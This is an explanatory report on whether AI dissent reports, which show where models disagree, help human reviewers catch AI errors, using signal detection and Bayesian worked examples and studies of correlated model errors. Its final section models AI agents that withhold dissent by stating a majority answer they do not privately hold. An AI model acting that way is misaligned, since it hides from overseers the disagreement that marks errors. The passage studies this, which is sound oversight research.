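# Whether AI dissent reports improve human oversight decisions

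## What AI dissent reports are and how review decisions are scored

An AI dissent report is the part of an AI system's output that shows where and why models, or parts of one model, disagreed. Suppose a company lawyer asks an AI service whether a contract lets a client cancel without paying a fee. Two of the service's three models answer yes, and the third answers no because clause 14 requires notice by a date that has already passed. The service gives the lawyer the majority answer, with an estimated 70% chance that it is correct, and prints the objection underneath. The lawyer must then approve or reject the answer.

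The reviewer is the person who, like the lawyer, sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. Regulators rely heavily on reviewers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A reviewer who approves everything complies with such a rule on paper but adds nothing. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A dissent report has to meet the same standard. Its warnings must make the lawyer hesitate over the AI's wrong answers, rather than over its answers in general.

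### Where dissent comes from

Companies already sell reports of disagreement between separate models. In March 2026 Microsoft added a mode called Council to Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes long research reports. According to a Microsoft post by gauravanand (2026), *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model then summarises where they agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar feature called Model Council. According to the trade news site CIOL, it sends a query to three models, and another model merges the answers, settles conflicts where it can and flags where the answers diverge. *The Star Chamber*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, gives programmers a similar view of several models' comments on their code.

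A product can use two models without giving anyone a dissent report. In Researcher's default mode, Critique, a second model reviews and improves the first one's draft, and the user sees only the finished text, not the objections. Microsoft reports better benchmark scores with Critique than with a single model, so the objections seem to help.

One model can also disagree with itself, because language models usually pick words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently on different runs. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared ten responses to one prompt. Several took overlap as a sign of reliability, roughly as a designer would hope, but one took differing answers as a sign that the model knew a lot.

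An AI system that takes in several kinds of data can produce conflicting verdicts from them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable, once from photographs, once from the technical specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both. Others saw all three verdicts, so they could tell when the photographs and the specifications led to different ones.

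Finally, a designer can assign a critic to object. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used the task of spotting fake reviews to test explanations that argue against a model's prediction. If a critic objects every time, the reviewer learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge the objection on its merits. When three models that usually agree disagree, however, the reviewer learns something from the disagreement even before reading their reasons.

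The 70% in the lawyer's case is graded uncertainty, not dissent. Graded uncertainty is a statement, in words, numbers or marks, of how likely an output is to be right. It often appears together with dissent, but either can appear without the other. Three models may all answer yes while each gives a 60% chance of being right, and two models may give opposite answers at 95% each. On its own, the 70% gives the lawyer a reason to check the output but doesn't show where to look, while the objection directs the lawyer to clause 14.

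### The usual experiment

Most researchers who study these decisions use a design called the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. In a deepfake study by Groh and colleagues (one of ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed), people watched a video and used a slider to show how sure they were that it was fake. They then saw a model's estimate and could adjust the slider. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice. Twenty used this kind of sequence and four showed the advice together with the question, with some studies using both designs.

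Researchers need a person's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, to tell whether the person followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Many studies therefore look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and compute two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

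Berger and colleagues analyzed datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, news headlines and the risk that an offender will be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with them, people usually kept their first answer. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

The design may partly explain that stubbornness, since people who have just committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. The lawyer, by contrast, sees the AI's answer before forming a view. Mishra and colleagues came closer to the lawyer's situation by showing the advice alongside the car listing from the start. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI, so the literature provides more evidence about laypeople with little at stake than about professionals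 who are held responsible for their mistakes.

### Four outcomes

A reviewer deciding whether to accept an AI output can do one of four things: accept a correct output, accept a wrong one (overreliance), reject a correct one (underreliance), or reject a wrong one (a corrective override). Dissent reports are meant to encourage corrective overrides.

The table gives invented counts for reviewers who each handle the same 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

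| Reviewer | Accepts right | Rejects right | Accepts wrong | Rejects wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only a single answer | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Sees dissent and grows warier of everything | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| Sees dissent and gets better at spotting errors | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The wary reviewer and the sharper reviewer each catch 15 of 20 errors. A study that measured only overreliance would give them the same score and count the dissent report as a success in both cases. But in catching five more errors, the wary reviewer also rejects 20 more good answers.

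What separates them is discrimination: the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, as distinct from accepting more or fewer of all outputs. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, puts a number on it. Let H be the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Convert each share to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, and subtract:

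d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For the reviewer who sees a single answer, H is 0.75 and F is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 0.67. For the wary reviewer the shares are 0.50 and 0.25, and d′ is 0.67 again. The wary reviewer is no better a judge than before and simply says no more often. The sharper reviewer, at 0.75 and 0.25, has a d′ of 1.35. A companion measure captures the general leaning:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a negative c tends to accept, and one with a positive c tends to reject. The single-answer reviewer has a c of −0.34 and the wary reviewer has a c of +0.34, while d′ is the same for both.

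In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed signal detection theory as a framework for oversight in general, because oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They treat an error as the signal, whereas Berger and colleagues treat a correct output as the signal. This difference reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′. The same formula gives a d′ of only about 0.4 for the cases of disagreement in Berger and colleagues' study, where people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice.

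The reviewer in the last row of the table, who accepts everything, makes more correct decisions than any other reviewer but catches no errors. When an AI is right most of the time, an accuracy score rewards agreeing with it, so a display that only makes people agree more often can look like an improvement. The table's numbers are invented, but the same problem appears in an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the AI was right on 75% of trials. People who saw only its combined verdict decided correctly on about 62%, and would have done better by accepting everything. They rejected right advice on 24.2% of all trials and wrong advice on 10.9%, so their overrides were wrong more than twice as often as they were right.

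AI advice can also change how people judge without changing how accurate they are. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes than people who worked alone.

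Overreliance rates are hard to compare across papers because definitions differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used questions from a law school admission test, counts reliance on any wrong advice, even when the person's first answer was also wrong. All of these scores also treat an output as simply right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct, or subjective. For example, a memo on the lawyer's contract could get the fee right and the deadline wrong, so neither accepting nor rejecting it would be quite correct.

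Calibration is a property of the stated probabilities, not of the reviewer. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers that a service marks as 70% likely should be right. A service that marked every output in the table as 80% likely would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 are right, but its probabilities would be useless for telling the outputs apart. To help anyone discriminate, the probabilities have to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

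### Why intelligence work is the closest precedent

Intelligence analysts have long reported uncertain judgments to people who mostly can't check them, and their agencies have formal rules for expressing both dissent and probability. In the United States, National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments, may carry alternative views in the text or in "footnotes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, requires analysts to tell their customers about significant differences in judgment and to choose from a fixed scale of probability terms. The pressure for such rules came partly from failure. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University,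 and in 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. Agencies also teach structured techniques against bias, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores evidence against rival explanations. Researchers began testing many of these practices on people well before anyone built a Model Council.

ODNI's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, released in January 2025, closely resembles an AI dissent report with graded uncertainty, except that the judgments come from agencies instead of models. Seven agencies took part in the assessment, which covers the unexplained illnesses known as Havana syndrome. The Washington Examiner's *Two US agencies break with rest of intelligence community on Havana syndrome* reports that five judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible and attached levels of confidence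 to that view. Of the other two, the reporters Landay and Banco wrote, one saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon on a small group of people, while the other saw an even chance that someone had developed such a weapon but thought its use unlikely.

### Two expectations

The argument for dissent reports is that a single answer hides any disagreement behind it. Before running their experiment, Mishra and colleagues reasoned that agreement between separate assessments gives a reviewer grounds to accept, while a split gives grounds to look harder. The lawyer, for example, can read clause 14 and check whether the date has passed. On its help page for Council, Microsoft makes the weaker claim that users can compare the models and choose an output "with higher confidence". Higher confidence doesn't guarantee a better choice, but a reviewer who knows where to look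 could plausibly have both.

One argument against dissent reports is that dissenters are often wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 686 questions on which language models in a debate had split. Siding with the minority every time would have corrected 175 wrong answers and replaced 511 right ones with wrong ones. A reviewer who can't tell when the minority is right gains little from knowing that there was dissent. Dissent reports also give reviewers more to read. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) routinely sampled five to ten answers from a model, found the amount of text overwhelming, and struggled to see what the answers had in common. A reviewer who can't work through the arguments may rely on whether the models appear to agree, trusting them more when they do and less when they don't. The result from Mishra and colleagues partly supports this, since visible agreement made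 people accept more advice but visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

People could change their decisions under either expectation, so a change alone doesn't show which is right. If dissent exposes errors, corrective overrides should rise while rejections of correct output stay about the same, and d′ should increase. If dissent only changes how readily people agree with the AI, corrective overrides and rejections of correct output should rise or fall together and d′ should stay the same, even in a study that reports less overreliance or higher accuracy.

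## When a dissent signal can help, in theory

The mere fact that models disagree can help a reviewer only if they disagree more often when the output is wrong than when it is right. Even then, reporting the disagreement can do more harm than good, depending on how often the AI is wrong and what the reviewer does after seeing the dissent.

Suppose the lawyer's AI service answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contracts and gets 100 of them wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and the service reports dissent whenever the two answers differ. The service therefore reports dissent on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones.

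### How dissent changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of an error after the signal = odds of an error before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears on wrong outputs divided by how often it appears on right ones. Dissent appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so its ratio is 3. Before the lawyer knows whether the models disagree, the odds of an error are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Dissent triples the odds to 1 to 3, which means 25% of the disputed answers are wrong (60 of 240). When the models agree, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 18, and about 5% of the undisputed answers are wrong (40 of 760).

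A disputed answer is therefore almost five times as likely to be wrong as an undisputed one, but it is still right three times out of four. The debates in *Minority Sentinel* had almost the same result, with the minority right about a quarter of the time. Dissent makes an error more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. That threshold is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

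A ratio of 1 would make dissent useless as a signal. Mishra and colleagues deliberately used this ratio in their used-car experiment, where the AI was right equally often whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed.

### What the reviewer does next

Two hypothetical reviewers accept all 760 undisputed answers and differ only in how they treat the 240 disputed ones. A guesser reverses half of the disputed answers regardless of content, which catches 30 errors but also reverses 90 right answers. A checker compares the disputed answers with the contracts and reverses 48 of the 60 wrong ones and only 9 of the 180 right ones. The table compares both reviewers with other policies.

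| Policy | Errors caught | Right answers lost | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reverse 120 answers picked at random | 12 | 108 | 804 |
| Guesser: reverse half the disputed answers | 30 | 90 | 840 |
| Checker: recheck the disputed answers | 48 | 9 | 939 |
| Recheck all 1,000 with the checker's skill | 80 | 45 | 935 |

The guesser does better than someone who reverses answers at random, but worse than someone who ignores dissent, because the answers the guesser reverses have a 75% chance of being right. Only the checker uses the dissent to do better than the AI.

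The last row shows that the signal adds to the checker's skill by picking out answers where an imperfect check does more good than harm. Disputed answers include three right ones for every wrong one, so rechecking them helps if reviewers reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. This checker rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 16. Among undisputed answers, the ratio would have to exceed 18. The checker would catch 32 of the 40 errors there but lose 36 of the 720 right answers, so 760 more checks would make the results slightly worse.

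*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI too much or too little and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. The guesser suffers both. Someone who can't tell which disputed answers are wrong should accept them all, and the guesser loses 60 correct decisions by not doing so. The checker makes 39 more correct decisions than someone who accepts them all, because the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

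The guesser also shows a weakness in d′ as a test of dissent reports. Over all 1,000 answers, the guesser accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.76. All of that comes from the signal, because the guesser's d′ is zero within the 240 disputed answers. An experiment therefore has to score disputed outputs separately to find out whether people judge them any better, and it also has to count correct decisions.

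### How accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors

For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer's accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a·x + (1 − a)·y

Here a is the AI's accuracy, x is the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and y is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The checker accepts 99% of right answers and rejects 48% of wrong ones, which gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.48, or 93.9%. Because the AI is right 90% of the time, raising x by one percentage point increases the result nine times as much as raising y by one point.

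Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what this means for a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Such a reviewer accepts the same share A of both, so x is A, y is 1 − A, and the formula becomes:

accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·A

If a reviewer accepts outputs at random from an AI that is better than chance, expected accuracy rises linearly with the share accepted. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accepting half the outputs gives 50% accuracy, accepting 90% gives 82%, and accepting all of them gives 90%. Judging reviewers by accuracy therefore rewards them for accepting more, even though a reviewer who accepts everything contributes nothing. Their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's own, but they can beat it by luck in a small sample. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who blindly accepts 95%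 of the outputs of an AI with 60% accuracy has about a 31% chance of beating it over 100 decisions.

The same gain in accuracy can come from reviewers accepting an AI's outputs less often or more often. In one hypothetical case, the AI is right 70% of the time and reviewers accept half its outputs at random, so they are right half the time. With one display, they accept only 30% of outputs, all of them correct. With another, they accept 90% and reject only correct outputs. Accuracy is 60% with either display, but with the second, reviewers catch none of the AI's errors. The used-car experiment found a milder version of this. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, while the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

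A reviewer can also be too suspicious. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts fewer than 80% of its outputs can't beat it, however good their judgment. Only 10% of the outputs are wrong, so more than half of the ones that reviewer rejects must be right. The service in the example reports dissent on 24% of its answers, and a lawyer who reversed all of those answers would certainly do worse than the AI.

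Extra compliance lowers accuracy when the reviewer is better than the AI. A lawyer who is right 95% of the time alone accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and rejects 95% of its wrong ones. If seeing models agree makes this lawyer defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time on a random 40% of questions, the lawyer accepts 97% of right answers but rejects only 57% of wrong ones, and accuracy drops from 95% to 93%. The same deference raises the accuracy of a lawyer who is right 70% of the time to 78%, even though the share of wrong answers that lawyer rejects falls from 70% to 42%. Both lawyers let more errors through, but an accuracy score would show a problem only for the better one.

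The reviewer may also be better than the AI on disputed answers but worse on undisputed ones. A lawyer who is right 80% of the time on all types of question is worse than the service overall, but better on the disputed answers, where the service is right only 75% of the time. By accepting the undisputed answers and deciding the rest alone, this lawyer would get 912 right, compared with the service's 900. But questions that divide the models are probably harder for lawyers too, and if the lawyer's accuracy on them fell to 75%, there would be no gain.

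### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

In the example, 40 errors carry no dissent because the second model makes the same mistakes. To see the effect of shared mistakes, suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 10 questions and both right on 810, so 1.2% of the 820 answers they agree on would be wrong. If they shared half their mistakes, both would be wrong on 50 questions and both right on 850, so 5.6% of the 900 answers they agree on would be wrong. Agreement would multiply the odds that an answer is right by nine in the first case, but by only 1.9 in the second.

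When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being wrong, whether or not they share other mistakes. But in this example, shared mistakes reduce the number of the first model's errors that disagreement flags from 90 to 50.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same programming task, also treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that a case is worth checking. The system's developers found their first silently wrong code translation only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, disagreed on one unit. They add that two different outputs can both be acceptable, so a difference doesn't prove an error. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit of German health insurers' websites,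 concludes that disagreement is reason enough to list a case for checking, but agreement isn't enough to close it.

Real models come close to sharing half their mistakes, or share more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the hypothetical pair that shares half its mistakes.

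A formula converts that correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is 1.4 for the three frontier models. It is 3.5 for a panel of ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, whose average correlation (ρ) is 0.21. Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 1.8 at the frontier models' level of correlation. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

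Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the rate of errors that no agreement signal can detect the "shared-error floor". It equals the probability that every model is wrong multiplied by the probability that they all then pick the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the second factor is 1. Liu's formula gives 50 undetectable errors per 1,000 for the pair that shares half its mistakes. Adding a third model with the same accuracy and correlation would cut that to 33, and adding a fourth would cut it to 24, while three independent models would leave one.

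Agreement between models can be strong evidence when models that get a question wrong tend to give different answers. Liu measured a floor of zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On one of the mathematics sets, which had only 30 problems, choosing answers by agreement across models gave 56.7% accuracy, against 36.7% for the most common answer from one model's repeated attempts. Agreement is weaker evidence for a lawyer asking yes-or-no questions, because any two models that are wrong give the same answer.

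Researchers disagree somewhat about why models fail together. The same questions may simply be hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that allowing for question difficulty greatly shrinks estimates of excess correlation and turns some slightly negative. Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment for their frontier models and saw almost no change on one dataset and a small fall on another. The cause makes little difference to the reviewer, since an error that both models make goes unmarked either way. But if difficulty is the cause, choosing a second model from a different company won't do much to reduce shared errors.

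Shared errors are also a reason to show reviewers the minority's answer instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A reviewer would still have to recognise the correct answer, and a larger panel is more likely to include a model that objects to it.

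### Dissent becomes rarer as models improve

Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, assuming each question has a single right answer. *Dissenting Explanations* expresses this as a bound: the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, and it reaches that sum only if the models never err on the same case. For yes-or-no questions the relationship is exact:

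disagreement rate = error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

In the lawyer's example, the service is wrong on 100 questions and the second model on 220 (the 40 errors they share and the 180 right answers it disputes). The bound is therefore 320 disputes, but each shared error counts twice toward that total and produces no dispute, so the actual number is 240. The two models used in the hotel-review experiment in *Dissenting Explanations* were 87% and 79% accurate, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% of reviews, but they disagreed on 10%. If those accuracies hold for the same reviews, both models were wrong on about 12% of them. The better model was wrong on 13%, so the other model shared nearly all of its mistakes.

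The maximum rate of disagreement falls as accuracy rises. Two 90% models can disagree on at most 20% of cases, and two 99% models on at most 2%. If the 99% models share half their mistakes, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs sees 10 disputes. Five of these mark an error by the main model, and its other five errors go unmarked. That is much better than before in absolute terms. But if the models share 80% of their mistakes, there are only 4 disputes, and they mark 2 of the main model's 10 errors.

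The evidence suggests that models share a larger portion of their mistakes as they become more accurate. High raw agreement doesn't prove this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models, each 90% accurate, would agree on at least 81% of cases by chance. They corrected for chance agreement and sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy. When they compared models from different developers within each band, the overlap in mistakes increased with accuracy.

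McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the consequence for review directly in *Harnessing Disagreement*, using two conventional classifiers that sort network traffic by threat severity. The classifiers were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of cases, and both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the researchers strengthened one classifier, disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases, and the share of the system's errors that occurred when the classifiers agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. The changes were small and the classifiers weren't language models, but the same pattern appeared in hospital readmission data.

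A designer could make dissent more frequent by choosing a weaker second model. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a weaker model also raises more false alarms. The lawyer's second model, which is only 78% accurate, marks 60 of the service's errors but disputes 180 right answers. A 90% accurate model that shared half the service's mistakes would mark 50 errors and dispute 50 right answers.

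### Unequal costs and limited time

So far, a missed error and a lost right answer have counted equally. But wrongly telling a client that it can cancel for free might do far more harm than wrongly telling it to expect a fee. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a lost right answer, reversing an answer without checking reduces expected harm whenever the odds of an error are better than 1 to k. This is true for disputed answers when k is above 3, and for undisputed answers when k is above 18.

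When k is between 3 and 18, dissent is useful even to a reviewer who can't check answers, who should reject the disputed ones and accept the rest. At a k of 10, the guesser's 30 caught errors are worth 300 and the 90 lost answers subtract 90, for a net gain of 210 over accepting everything. Rejecting all 240 disputed answers gains 420, and the checker gains 471. Below 3 or above 18, a reviewer who can't check should treat disputed and undisputed answers alike, so the signal is no use to them.

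Accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of error is worse than another. Schoeffer and colleagues show that their analysis also works with F-scores, a family of measures that can penalise accepting a wrong output more heavily than rejecting a right one. McDonnell and colleagues accepted lower accuracy because underrating a threat is more dangerous than overrating it. Their system takes the more severe verdict whenever its two classifiers disagree, and sends some cases where they agree to an analyst. If analysts correctly resolve every case they receive, the system reduces underrated threats from 4.8% of cases to 1.7%, compared with averaging the two classifiers. The share of exactly right labels falls from 80.8% to 73.6%.

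The checker may also have limited time. If they can recheck only 240 of the 1,000 answers and pick them at random, those will include about 24 errors, of which the checker will catch 19 while losing 11 right answers. Spending the same time on the disputed answers catches 48 errors and loses 9 right answers. This is the basic argument for using dissent to build review queues, but it assumes that the reviewer would otherwise have checked at random or not at all. A reviewer who used to check everything and now checks only disputed answers stops catching 32 errors among the undisputed ones, which is worse overall if a missed error does much more harm than a lost right answer.

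Rushing also makes checks less accurate. Suppose the checker hurries through the 240 disputes and rejects 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The ratio of those rates is 2.5, below the 3 needed to break even, so the checker catches 30 errors but rejects 36 right answers. A service that reports more dissent than its reviewers have time to examine can leave them worse off than if they had accepted every answer.

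## Whether disagreement and stated confidence mark AI errors

Researchers can test a warning signal before any reviewer sees it by running models on questions with known answers and checking whether disagreement or low confidence is more common when the model is wrong. Many report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.67, the same as for the invented reviewer who saw only one answer.

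### When models split after a debate

In *Minority Sentinel*, three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 benchmark questions alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. They still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions. The minority was right in about a quarter of those splits, but the share ranged from 14% on a test of pronoun reference to 47% on commonsense questions.

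The study's counts suggest that split answers were no riskier than unanimous ones, contrary to what a reviewer would naturally assume. The rates are easy to calculate for the pronoun test because each question has only two possible answers. The majority was wrong in 21 of the 150 splits (14%), and all three models were wrong on 30 of the other 182 questions (16%). Over all six benchmarks, the rates are 25.5% for splits and 25.8% for unanimous answers, if the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong, as the paper's scoring assumes. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. These models are well behind current ones, and the splits had remained after two rounds of debate, which may have made disagreement a weaker sign of error.

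How the models argued was more informative than how they voted. The researchers turned each debate into 22 features. Ten describe the argument, such as how often agents changed position and which side brought new points. Four describe the votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's grades of the quality of the reasoning, given without knowing the right answer. A conventional classifier built from decision trees then estimated the probability that the minority was right, and the system overturned the majority only when that probability passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each benchmark to maximize accuracy while keeping at least 95% of the majority's right answers. As an alternative, they had GPT-4o judge the debates directly.

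| Rule for the 686 splits | Right minorities adopted | Wrong minorities adopted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The researchers blame the judge's failure on blind spots it shares with the debaters. The counts suggest it also intervened too readily. GPT-4o sided with 40% of the right minorities and 18% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But wrong minorities outnumbered right ones by 2.9 to 1, so the ratio had to exceed 2.9 for its interventions to help overall. The classifier's ratio was about 13, because it intervened only 48 times.

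The classifier's overall AUROC was 0.74. It reached 0.96 on school mathematics, where a minority that finds an arithmetic slip leaves a clear trace in the debate, but only 0.58 on pronouns, barely better than chance. The gain of 1.7 points is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the thresholds on the same predictions they scored. With one threshold for every benchmark, the gain falls to 1.1 points out of a possible 10.

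### When models answer separately

There is better evidence that disagreement marks errors when the models haven't conferred. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures disagreement by how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On a broad test of knowledge, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

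Disagreement between models also helps mark errors when combined with a model's disagreement with itself. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined the two for small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the AUROC rose for nearly every model and dataset. The combination helped most where models were usually accurate but occasionally confidently wrong. It helped little where every model was already right more than 90% of the time. On one summarising task, it sometimes made results worse for the strongest models, possibly because the weaker ones disagreed for bad reasons.

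Some easily obtained forms of disagreement are not worth collecting. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of one very small model, stored at different numerical precisions. The spread of the model's own probabilities over the possible answers, which needs no extra computation, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68. Disagreement between the copies detected errors about as well, with no measurable improvement. Asking the question again with the options in a different order added more information than comparing the copies did.

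These comparisons miss mistakes that the models share, and on some material models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues measured 42% on a leaderboard where most questions have ten options and random picking would give 13%. Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on that leaderboard and by only 2 on another. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

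Some of this overlap arises because all models are prone to certain wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to remove that part for 38 models on ten benchmarks by checking how often the other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. The remaining overlap averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 for the least alike, while differences in meaning had almost no effect. They measured structural likeness by how much space a file-compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together. A designer could use this measure to choose a second model without an answer key, although its correlation with overlap is modest and was clearly distinguishable from zero on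 only four of the ten benchmarks.

### How dissent disappears before the report

If models confer before the system writes its report, some of the dissent may be gone by then. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of this from four behaviours that earlier studies had observed in AI agents:

- **Withholding.** An agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability c.
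- **Internalisation.** Having done so, it adopts that answer privately too, with probability a.
- **Reconsideration.** An agent that states its own answer may rethink it, with a probability that rises with the share of other agents it sees dissenting. The constant ρ sets how steeply.
- **Correction.** An agent that rethinks ends up at the right answer with probability r.

Suppose almost every agent starts out wrong. Each round then multiplies the share of agents who are right by

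1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

The correct minority grows only if this exceeds 1, which happens when withholding stays below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. A group can therefore recover from a wrong majority if its agents hide their dissent half the time, but not if they hide it 60% of the time. If agents never came to believe what they said, c* would be 1 and the group could recover unless every dissenter stayed silent.

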